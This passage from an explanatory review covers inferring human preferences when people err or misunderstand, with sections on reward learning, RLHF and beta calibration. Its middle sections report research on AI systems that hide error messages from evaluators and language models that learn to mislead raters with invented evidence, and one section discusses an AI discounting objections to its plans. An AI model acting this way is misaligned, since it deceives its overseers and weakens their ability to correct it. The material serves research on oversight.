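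The difference grows as the diner keeps going back to V. After ten visits in a row, a learner that assumes the diner knows both cafés is practically certain that they prefer V. A learner that allows for ignorance gives this a probability of 0.57, which is lower than after the first visit. Someone who knew of N would probably have gone there at least once in ten visits, so the diner's never going there suggests that they haven't heard of it. A single visit to N would show that they now know of it, and if they had known of it all along, their visits to V would count in full as evidence that they prefer V.

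### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

A learner can infer what a person knew instead of assuming it in advance. Evans and colleagues built one that considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, random error and impatience, and uses Bayes' rule to find which best explain what someone did.

In the example of the person who walks past a closed noodle shop to a vegetarian café, the learner's conclusion about noodles depends on what the person believed. If they were sure the shop was open, a strong desire for noodles best explains their route. If they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence about whether they wanted noodles. The learner keeps both possibilities until it sees evidence that distinguishes them.

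The same model covers people who change their minds as a temptation gets closer. It divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + k × d, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, they take the $100. Some people foresee this change and avoid the temptation. Others don't, so they also have a false belief, but about their own future choices.

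In one test, the learner was given three outings by the same person. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and one ended at a vegetarian café after a detour that avoided a doughnut shop. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, while a version that couldn't represent changes of mind inferred that they preferred doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same outings to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café. An even split is within the margin of error, so this is better evidence that people don't simply count visits than that they agree with the learner.

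In another experiment, 71 people wrote explanations for one of two routes without knowing what the walker knew. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three the model rated highest, and false beliefs ranked above temptation. These experiments test whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether they are correct. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

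Steinhardt and Evans give another example in a 2017 post. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Each explanation implies a different preference.

A person's plans can also be hidden from the learner. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that infers they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. One that accounts for the plan can reach 100%, but small errors in its model may bring it below 99%. A designer who judges the two by their predictions would then choose the wrong one. This is another case where a model that predicts people better can be worse at inferring what they want.

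More data may not help if it is the wrong kind. Online services hold brief records of many people, or long records that cover only what people do online. Such records might show a student reading course notes every night but not the exam that made the reading worthwhile.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a learner watching someone with nine days to finish a tedious paper. After six days of delay, a learner that allowed only for random error was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. When she finished it on the last day, this learner attributed everything she had done to random error and returned to roughly its starting estimate. A learner that also allowed for impatience never became confident that she didn't care.

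### Learning how people think a system works

People can know exactly what they want and still misunderstand the controls. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate such misunderstandings in three steps:

1. People attempt tasks whose goals the learner already knows.
2. The learner finds the beliefs about the controls under which their actions would have been nearly optimal.
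3. It uses those beliefs to work out what the people want in new tasks.

One practice task is not enough. If the learner only sees someone trying to reach one target, it could explain everything they do by assuming they think every button leads straight there. Adding tasks with other targets rules this out, because the same button can't lead straight to all of them.

Reddy and colleagues simulated people on a 7-by-7 grid who had wrong beliefs about the buttons, so that someone who pressed "left" might move down. Standard methods, which assume that people understand the controls, failed to learn what these people wanted. The same kind of method succeeded when it was given estimates of their beliefs. A method that estimated beliefs and goals together did better than chance but much worse than the method given the estimates. One reason to expect this gap is Armstrong and Mindermann's result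 that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes.

The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and Bhatia later used. The players behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant program used this estimate of how players expected the game to behave to work out where they meant each key press to take the craft, then fired whichever thrusters would get it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often (p < 0.0001) and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

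This shows that the estimate was useful, but not that the players believed the game was slower. People who understood the physics but reacted slowly might have played much the same way. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the rules but plan with a simplified version of them. Which explanation is right matters little for helping someone land, but it could matter for inferring what they want. The researchers tested that inference only on simulated people.

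The method has the same practical weakness as calibrating beta, because someone has to give people goals to pursue. It also assumes that people's beliefs stay the same, which would not hold for the people Abdel Sadek and colleagues study, because they are still learning.

### When evaluators see only part of what an AI did

People who rate an AI's work often can't see all of it. For example, a user may give a chatbot a thumbs up or down without opening the web pages it read. Lang, Foote and colleagues study this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, an evaluator sees a record of events, such as a log, and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator then compares two records by the Boltzmann formula, using the average value of the events they think may have produced each one.

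Ordinary training treats evaluators as if they had seen the events themselves. It therefore learns how good the AI's behaviour looks, not how good it is. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events, s, and let G_obs(s) be the value that an evaluator expects after seeing the record of it. The evaluator can then make two kinds of error:

- The overestimation error is G_obs(s) − G(s) if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.
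- The underestimation error is G(s) − G_obs(s) if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

A policy is an AI's rule for choosing what to do. J is the average of G when the AI follows a policy, and J_obs is the average of G_obs. The researchers use these to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate the AI more on average, and it looks better (J_obs is higher).
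- In overjustification, evaluators underestimate the AI less on average, but it does worse (J is lower).

Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything. The researchers illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets their supervisor for an hour a week. The student could spend the whole hour describing last week's work, but then they would have no time to discuss what to do next.

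Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record. Suppose one policy looks as good as possible but is not the best, and another is the best but doesn't look it. Compared with the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reasoning is short:

1. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error.
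2. The first policy looks better than the second but is worse, so J_obs − J is larger for the first.
3. The first policy must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is worse is overjustification.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The AI can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure loses 6 points instead of 5 because the user doesn't want the AI to hide it. If the log shows only the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI stopped or hid a failure.

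In the first case below, the installation works 50% of the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a log showing only the driver hides a failure. In the second, the installation works 10% of the time, and the evaluator thinks that chance is 90%.

| After installing the driver, the AI | Case 1: true average | Case 1: how it looks | Case 2: true average | Case 2: how it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
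| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training favours hiding errors, although showing them is better for the user. The evaluator scores a hidden failure at −2 and a visible one at −4. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. Training would no longer favour hiding errors if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

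In the second case, the AI should stop, but the evaluator is so suspicious of short logs that stopping looks very bad. Training therefore favours an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because the failure is visible. This problem is called overjustification. A more suspicious evaluator prevents the first problem but can cause the second. Neither would occur if evaluators knew exactly how the AI behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, but the researchers consider this unrealistic.

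### Why the right model of an evaluator may not be enough

Even if the training process correctly models what evaluators see and believe, it may be unable to work out what they want. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the training process can learn only their average value from the evaluator's ratings.

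Success is actually worth 11 whether error messages are on or off, but the ratings would be the same if it were worth 0 with them on and 22 with them off. An AI that inferred those values would suppress error messages, and more ratings of the same kind could never correct it.

More generally, even unlimited comparisons leave two things undetermined. The first is a constant added to every value, which is harmless because it doesn't change which behaviour is best. The second is any change to the reward function that cancels out on average, under the evaluator's beliefs, for every record they could see. The researchers call this second thing the ambiguity, and it can be large enough to make very bad behaviour seem optimal.

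The researchers compared ordinary training with training that correctly modelled a simulated evaluator's beliefs. The new method found the best behaviour in three of four cases, and ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth case (case 1 in the table), the AI still hid errors because of the ambiguity. The theory also predicts ambiguity in one of the three successes, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also constructed an example in which values that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does.

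If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the model of the evaluator's beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values. That is more reassuring than the worst cases Skalse and Abate found for other errors. But the bound is weak when two sets of values would produce almost the same ratings.

Nobody could write down an evaluator's probability for every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré (2025) describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. An evaluator's rating is the sum of the features they think are present, each multiplied by how much they like it. They cite an early experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball that was really behind it. A learner that knows people thought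 the hand was holding the ball can take their approval as evidence that they want the ball held.

In another example, a reviewer rates several programs and misses a security flaw in one of them. Even if the learner knows the reviewer missed it, the ratings don't show how the reviewer feels about security flaws, because a reward function that favours flaws fits the ratings as well as one that penalises them. Adding a program in which the reviewer notices a flaw solves the problem, even if they still miss the first one. The ratings are sufficient if you can get every combination of features that can really occur by adding and subtracting the combinations people think they saw.

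A designer won't know a reviewer's beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré also consider broader models that can represent everything the true model can. A broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, but if it leaves none, the designer can use it without knowing the true model. Like a long list of possible goals, a broader model is less likely to exclude the truth but may need more evidence. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to supply the features, but their work is theoretical and they have not tested this.

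### How often people approve wrong answers

People can also miss errors when everything they need is in front of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied 35 people who judged answers to questions about long passages and 10 students who judged programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer and ten per program. They could read the passage or run the program, and earned more for correct judgements.

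The researchers collected judgements before and after training two small language models to earn high ratings. For the questions, one version of the training used a model of how people had judged similar arguments, and the other used a model of general preferences from a public chatbot site. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

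| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' work after training, but the models were barely more accurate. In the first version of the question task, evaluators made the wrong judgement 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They tried at least as hard after the models were trained, using the full three minutes on questions as they had before and spending slightly longer on programs.

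The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the ratings rather than from training itself.

These figures limit how much a learner should infer from approval. Even if the evaluators in the first row had approved every right answer, an approval would have multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 2.4 before training and 1.5 after. Training on approval therefore made approval less informative. If a learner's estimate of how much people know is fixed, it can be right at the start and become too high during training.

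The study covered two tasks and models that are now old and weak. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests that the underlying problem has persisted. Its evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, which could hide factual errors. They also found the work mentally overwhelming, which may have affected their judgements. But this paper used a limited set of prompts from particular fields, and it doesn't show how often people approve wrong answers from today's best models. Those models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

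### What it costs to assume people know too little

Steinhardt and Evans point out that the learner can also make the opposite error. If someone knows more than the learner thinks, a sensible plan can look irrational.

Lang and Forré's code reviewer can illustrate this, with invented numbers. Suppose working code is worth 1 point to the reviewer and a security flaw subtracts 5. They rate two working programs, one with a flaw. They give both programs 1 point if they miss the flaw, but give the faulty one −4 if they notice it.

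| What the learner assumes | If the reviewer missed the flaw | If the reviewer noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| They noticed it | Flaws don't matter to them | Flaws cost 5 (correct) |
| They missed it | Working code is worth 1, and the cost of flaws is unknown | Working code is worth −1.5, and the cost of flaws is unknown |

In the last cell, the learner thinks the two programs looked identical to the reviewer. If it treats the difference between the ratings as noise and averages them, it dismisses a valid objection and concludes that the reviewer dislikes working code. The difference is a sign that the learner's assumption is wrong, because programs that look the same should get similar ratings. But a learner that saw only the faulty program's rating would have no difference to notice.

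An AI that underestimates how much people know can carry on when it should stop, as can one that assumes too low a beta. Suppose the AI is 80% sure a plan is good, and someone objects. An informed person would object to 90% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, while an uninformed person would object to half of each.

| What the AI assumes about the person | Probability that the plan is good after the objection |
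|---|---|
| Certainly informed | 0.31 |
| 25% chance of being informed | 0.73 |
| Has misunderstood and judges plans the wrong way round | 0.97 |

The objection lowers the AI's confidence to even odds only if the AI gives at least a 75% chance that the person is informed. If the AI assumes that the person has misunderstood, the objection makes it more confident. An AI may have good reason to discount people who lack information it has, as in Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game. But it should have evidence of a specific misunderstanding before it treats an objection as support.

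The figures from Wen and colleagues are a reason to discount approval, but they don't justify discounting objections by the same amount. When flaws are hard to see, someone who knows little will usually approve, so an objection suggests they have found one. Suppose a reviewer objects to only half of all bad plans and to 5% of good ones. If the AI is 80% sure that a plan is good, the reviewer's approval raises that to only 88%, while an objection lowers it to 29%.

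## Whether the advice holds for language models trained on human ratings

Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err towards a low beta rests mainly on gridworlds, where the learner compared 1,000 reward functions of the same overall size. With language models, developers usually fit one reward function, which can be any size, and then limit how far the model moves from its starting behaviour. In this set-up, assuming a low beta can make the model change more.

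### How training on comparisons works

Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is often a language model that outputs a single score instead of words. The developers then tune the original language model to produce answers that score highly. A model that pursues high scores too hard may exploit flaws in the reward model, so the tuning includes a penalty for change. It maximises

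average reward − τ × (KL divergence from the starting model)

τ (tau) is the penalty weight, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. The best possible result has a simple form:

tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / τ)

If one answer's reward exceeds another's by τ, tuning makes the odds of the model giving the first answer rather than the second about 2.7 times as high. A smaller τ therefore lets tuning change the model more.

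Here "beta" still means the reliability of raters, but papers on language models often use it for something else. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), it is the "tilt strength", and a larger value moves the model further from its starting behaviour. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, it is the penalty weight, and a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour.

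### Why a wrong beta can leave rankings intact

Comparisons can't separate beta from the size of the rewards, because only their product affects people's choices. If people prefer A to B 88% of the time, for example, beta times the reward gap is 2. With enough data and no limit on the size of rewards, the reward model therefore learns

inferred gap = true gap × true beta / assumed beta

A wrong beta stretches or shrinks every gap between the answers' rewards by the same factor, so the answers stay in the right order. A developer who only uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers would get the same pick with any positive beta.

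Tuning also depends on the size of the gaps. Suppose the true beta is 1, the true gap is 2, τ is 0.5, and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer.

| Assumed beta | Inferred gap | Probability of the better answer after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 |

Here, overestimating people makes the tuned model change less. This follows from the standard formulas, and no experiment seems to have tested it directly.

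In this example, the answer with the higher score really is better, so the model tuned with an assumed beta of 2 loses the most reward, 0.24 on average, because it changes least. A smaller change helps when the reward model is wrong. Suppose the starting model gives a flawed answer one time in 1,000, and with the correct beta the reward model would score that answer 4 points above a good one. After tuning, the model gives the flawed answer 5% of the time if the developer assumed a beta of 2, 75% if they assumed 1, and 99.99% if they assumed 0.5.

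The assumed beta and the penalty weight affect the result only through their product:

change in log odds = (true beta × true gap) / (assumed beta × τ)

Doubling τ therefore has the same effect as doubling the assumed beta. In DPO, the two merge into a single setting, so a developer can't trust raters more without also penalising change more. A developer who adjusts τ until the model behaves well may correct a wrong beta without knowing it.

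### When the direction changes back

The reversal depends on the reward model being free to learn rewards of any size. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), developers normalise the reward model's outputs to keep training stable. If they divide the rewards by their spread, the assumed beta cancels out and all three rows of the table become the same. If they only shift the average to zero, the gaps between rewards don't change and the reversal remains. If the rewards must have a fixed size from the start, as in the gridworlds, a wrong beta changes which rewards fit best, and the earlier advice may apply.

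The amount of data also matters. Suppose the reward model's prior for the gap between the answers has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its estimate is the most probable gap given the comparisons.

| Comparisons seen | Inferred gap if beta is 0.5 | If beta is 1 | If beta is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, and A wins | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 10, and A wins 9 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| 100, and A wins 88 | 3.03 | 1.83 | 0.97 |

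A low beta is the cautious choice after one comparison, because it leads to the smallest gap and the smallest change, but after 100 comparisons it leads to the largest. Raters seldom compare the same two answers 100 times, but a reward model also learns from comparisons of similar answers, so how much data is enough depends on how well the model generalises.

If a systematic bias leads most raters to prefer the worse answer, the reward model ranks that answer higher at any positive beta. Assuming a high beta only limits how far the model moves in the wrong direction.

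### When some raters are better than others

A single wrong beta preserves the ranking only if it is wrong by the same factor for every comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that avoid this assumption by giving each rater a separate beta.

Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 0 and 1. Careless raters with a beta of 0.5 compare A with B, and careful raters with a beta of 3 compare C with B. A reward model that assumes a beta of 1 for everyone scores each answer at its value multiplied by its raters' beta. That gives A a score of 1 and C a score of 3, so the model wrongly ranks C first. Neither more ratings of the same kind nor a different shared beta would correct this.

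One number per rater may still be too simple, since someone may judge code well and medical advice badly. Some newer models let beta vary with the type of question or the rater's background.

Raters can also be unreliable in different ways. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of a rater's commitment. In one, a half-committed rater answers at random half the time and otherwise follows the standard formula. In the other, they follow the formula with half the usual beta. If the reward gap is 2, the rater picks the better answer 69% of the time under the random-answer model and 73% under the low-beta model. If the gap is 6, the figures are 75% and 95%. A developer can therefore use easy questions to tell the two kinds of rater apart. Adjusting beta suits only the second kind, whose accuracy keeps improving as questions get easier.

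In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) corrects for how each person uses a rating scale. The method fits a slope and an offset for each person to convert the reward model's score into the rating that person would give. It then moves both numbers towards the group average, especially for people who gave few ratings. In data from 1,394 people who scored answers from 0 to 100, the typical error in predicting ratings not used for fitting fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points.

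The reward model picked the answer a person preferred 68.3% of the time, with or without the correction. This is expected, because applying a positive slope and an offset to one person's scores can't change their order. But tuning uses the scores themselves, not just their order. In a trial, the uncorrected reward stopped working once the model had moved far enough from its starting behaviour, while the corrected reward kept working.

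This is only indirect evidence about beta. Much of the improvement came from the offsets, which cancel when one person compares two answers. The slopes also measure how widely people spread their scores, and someone can use a narrow range consistently.

### Setting beta for each comparison

A particular comparison may mislead even a good rater. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) lets the relation between reward and choice vary from one comparison to the next. Horter and colleagues go further by lowering beta when a comparison looks biased.

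Their method asks a language model to estimate the probability, D, that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. It then sets

beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

θ is the threshold at which beta equals 0.5, and k sets how sharply it changes. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so beta is 0.95 when D is 0.3 but only 0.05 when D is 0.5.

The researchers used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases, such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first thing they learn. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated the ratings instead of collecting them from people, marking the biased answer as preferred in three comparisons out of four. They then trained a reward model and tuned a small language model, Mistral 7B.

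Before tuning, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. The table shows how often it did so afterwards.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Fixed beta of 1 | Beta set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each correct one, fixed betas of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 performed as badly as a beta of 1, and so did random values. This is expected because beta multiplies the reward, so a shared beta can't change which answer has more support. But the experiment doesn't test which fixed value is more cautious, because every version had moved almost entirely to the biased answers.

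The method also improved a second model, Qwen3 8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. Mistral's score on a general test of truthfulness did not change significantly.

A smaller experiment with 205 questions showed why the method works. The model answered correctly 9.4% of the time when beta depended only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, and 54.6% of the time when beta depended on the answer the rater had chosen. When a rater avoids the bias, their answer is useful evidence, but lowering beta for the whole question discounts it.

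But a beta that depends on the rater's choice no longer describes how people choose. If the correct answer is 2 points better, the rater picks it with probability 0.87 when beta is 0.95, and picks the biased answer with probability 0.48 when beta is 0.05. These probabilities add up to more than 1. Beta here acts as a weight on each label. With three biased labels for each correct one, the correct answer scores higher if its label has more than three times the weight of each biased label.

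The method depends on how well the language model judging the labels recognises each bias. Compared with a fixed beta, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also needed 20 correctly labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge systematically got things backwards, and they reversed its scores there.

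These questions have correct answers, so overruling the raters is easy to justify. Overruling them is harder to justify when people disagree about what they value, because the judge may treat an unusual preference as a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

### Whether raters judge outcomes or decisions

The comparison formula also requires an assumption about what raters score. Standard training assumes they add up the rewards of the events they saw. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge whether the decisions were good, which matters when a bad decision turns out well by luck. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues add that this judgement may depend on how capable people think the AI is (*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, 2025).

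One of their examples separates the three possibilities. An AI can take a safe route worth 0 or a risky one that leads to a choice between winning 10 and losing 10. Raters see only the first step, before any reward.

- Raters who judge only what they saw have no preference, because nothing has happened yet.
- Raters who judge the decision and expect the AI to choose perfectly from then on prefer the risky route, which is worth 10.
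- Raters who expect the AI to choose wrongly 70% of the time prefer the safe route, because the risky one is worth −4 on average.

If training assumes the wrong kind of rater, it wrongly treats a sensible judgement as a preference for safety or risk, at any value of beta.

The researchers tested the effect of raters' beliefs in a gridworld with a goal and two cliffs. The AI made random moves at a fixed rate, and simulated raters compared 100 of its routes while assuming a rate that could be wrong. The table shows the AI's average score after training.

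| Rate the raters assumed | AI never moves at random | Real rate 10% | Real rate 30% | Real rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was when the real rate was 10%, where raters who thought the AI never made random moves did better than raters who knew the truth. Neither overestimating nor underestimating the rate was always safer. A flawless AI lost 4.45 points when raters assumed a rate of 50%, while an AI with a real rate of 50% lost only 1.09 when raters assumed 0%. But the same AI lost 3.55 when raters assumed 10%, about twice the loss when raters assumed 50% and the real rate was 10%.

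In one study, participants compared videos of a simulated self-driving car, choosing between faster and more careful driving. Beforehand, some saw a video of the car driving well, some saw it crash, and some saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred careful driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video beforehand.

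The result suggests that beliefs about an AI can affect ratings, but it doesn't show whether people judge outcomes or decisions. The researchers excluded 121 of the 259 participants, 113 through attention and quality checks and eight at random to make the groups equal. They analysed only answers given with extreme confidence.

Whether raters judge outcomes or decisions may matter little for a short chatbot answer, because they see the whole result. It probably matters more for AI systems that carry out long tasks. If such a system deletes files without checking and nothing goes wrong, raters who judge the outcome will approve, while those who judge the decision will object. Training has to account for which of the two raters were judging, just as it has to account for raters who can't see everything the AI did.

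### How rational language models expect people to be

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers, simulate users and work out what people want, and these models have their own assumptions about people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They asked the models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using 9,831 problems with known human answers.

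When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were noisier and matched neither people nor the rule well. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were closer to what people did.

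The researchers also asked the models to infer what someone liked from what they chose. For choices between groups of sweets, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those people had made in an earlier study. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so a model can seem to understand someone while sharing this mistake. Agreement between a language model and human observers is therefore weak evidence that either has inferred the right preference.

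These models often behaved as if beta in the Boltzmann formula were very high. But beta alone can't describe the error, because people also depart in consistent ways from choosing the highest average payoff, such as by avoiding risk.

No one seems to have repeated the full experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini, on a similar task, predicting people's choices between lotteries from details such as age and income. Both predicted more caution than people showed, though o1-mini came closer. Liu, Geng and colleagues found a different error, in which models predicted that people would choose by average payoff, which ignores risk.

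Most newer studies examine models' own choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on a small set of gambles. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a payoff maximiser. For people the correlation was 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximise payoff. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports that models choose more rationally when they reason before answering. A review in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) finds that in games, models are often fairer or more cooperative than people, or play closer to what game theory predicts.

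Newer models are not rational in every respect, however. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models often answer questions about beliefs rationally, but become more like people on questions about preferences. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, on choices between a standard product and a more expensive one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt gave cues associated with buying for pleasure rather than practical need. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced this effect.

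A model's own choices don't show what it expects people to choose, though the two were close in 2024. GPT-4o's choices when simulating a person had a correlation of 0.90 with the payoff rule, compared with 0.94 for its predictions of people's choices. If the two are still close, today's reasoning models probably overestimate how consistently people maximise payoffs, but this needs a direct test.

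Recognising a bias may also be easier for a model than expecting one. When Horter and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which of two answers was more biased, it was right 98% of the time on their smaller set of questions. But a model that infers what a user wants has to consider the possibility of bias unprompted.

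## Designs that reduce the need to choose a direction

A designer who doesn't know how reliable someone is can avoid committing to one value of beta. Calibration can narrow the range of plausible values, and where it isn't practical, the learner can consider several values at once. The learner can also allow for being wrong when it acts, by planning cautiously, falling back on a safe routine or asking a question.

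### Averaging over several values of beta

Suppose again that a person prefers A to B by one point but picks B by mistake. Starting from even odds, a learner that assumes a beta of 5 gives the true reward function a probability of 0.007 after seeing this choice. Now suppose the learner instead considers betas of 0.5 and 5 equally likely. If A is better, the probability of picking B is the average of 0.378 and 0.007, or 0.19. If B is better, it is 0.81. The learner therefore gives the true reward function a probability of 0.19.

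Almost all of that 0.19 comes from the lower beta. If the person prefers A, the mistake is 56 times as probable with a beta of 0.5 as with a beta of 5, so the learner infers that someone who prefers A must have chosen carelessly. Raising the higher beta, even to infinity, would only lower the true reward function's probability to 0.189, half of what it would be with the lower beta alone.

The table shows what this protection costs, using the average log loss after one choice. Ignoring the person would give 0.69.

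| What the learner assumes | If the true beta is 5 | If the true beta is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| beta = 5 | 0.04 | 1.89 |
| beta = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.22 | 0.76 |

With a careless person, the averaging learner still does slightly worse than one that ignores the person. After a single choice, averaging is the same as assuming a beta of 1.44. Averaging helps after more choices, because the learner can then work out which beta fits, provided the size of the rewards is fixed. If the person picks A ten times in a row, the probability of the higher beta rises from 50% to 99%.

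That also weakens the protection. If the same person then makes a mistake about a new pair of options, the true reward function is left with a probability of only 0.010. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that allows for changes over time in both beta and the person's goal, which would help with someone who starts out careful and gets tired.

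Averaging over several betas helps much less when all of them are high. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) suggests assuming that people err between 0.1% and 5% of the time, which corresponds to betas of about 3 to 7 when rewards run from 0 to 1. If the learner gave equal weight to betas of 3 and 7, the single mistake would leave the true reward function with a probability of 0.024.

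### When every model on the list is wrong

Averaging models by Bayes' rule assumes that one of them is right. If none is, the learner eventually settles on the model closest to the data, according to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017). A learner watching a person would therefore settle on the model that best predicts the person's behaviour, but that model may be a poor guide to their goals.

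The short-sighted person from the earlier example always takes a nearby reward worth 2 and never considers a distant one, which is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. After one choice, a learner that averages over betas of 0.1 and 10 has an average log loss of 0.87, far below the 10 it would get from a beta of 10 alone. After ten identical choices, it assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to the distant reward being worth 1, and its average log loss has risen to 4.0. A beta of 10 predicts such consistent behaviour best, so the learner now gives it nearly all the weight.

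The learner can also become confident in one of two models that are equally bad. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin while considering only two possibilities, that heads comes up 20% or 80% of the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, so a lead of ten gives odds of about a million to one. After 100 tosses, one side leads by ten or more about 37% of the time. A learner could make the same mistake about a person who has no preference between A and B if it assumes they must have one. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same kind of overconfidence in published work in macroeconomics and neuroscience.

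Adding a model of the right bias helps a lot. If the learner gives a 10% chance that the person is short-sighted, the probability that the distant reward is worth 4 never falls below 15%, however often the person repeats the choice. Chan and colleagues found that the model does not need to have the exact strength of the bias.

But a designer can't make averaging safe by including every conceivable model. One of them would describe a person who reliably picks the worse option. If that model had the same weight as its opposite, the two would cancel out and the learner would learn nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour can't determine the weights, so the designer has to choose them.

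### Planning for the worst plausible goal

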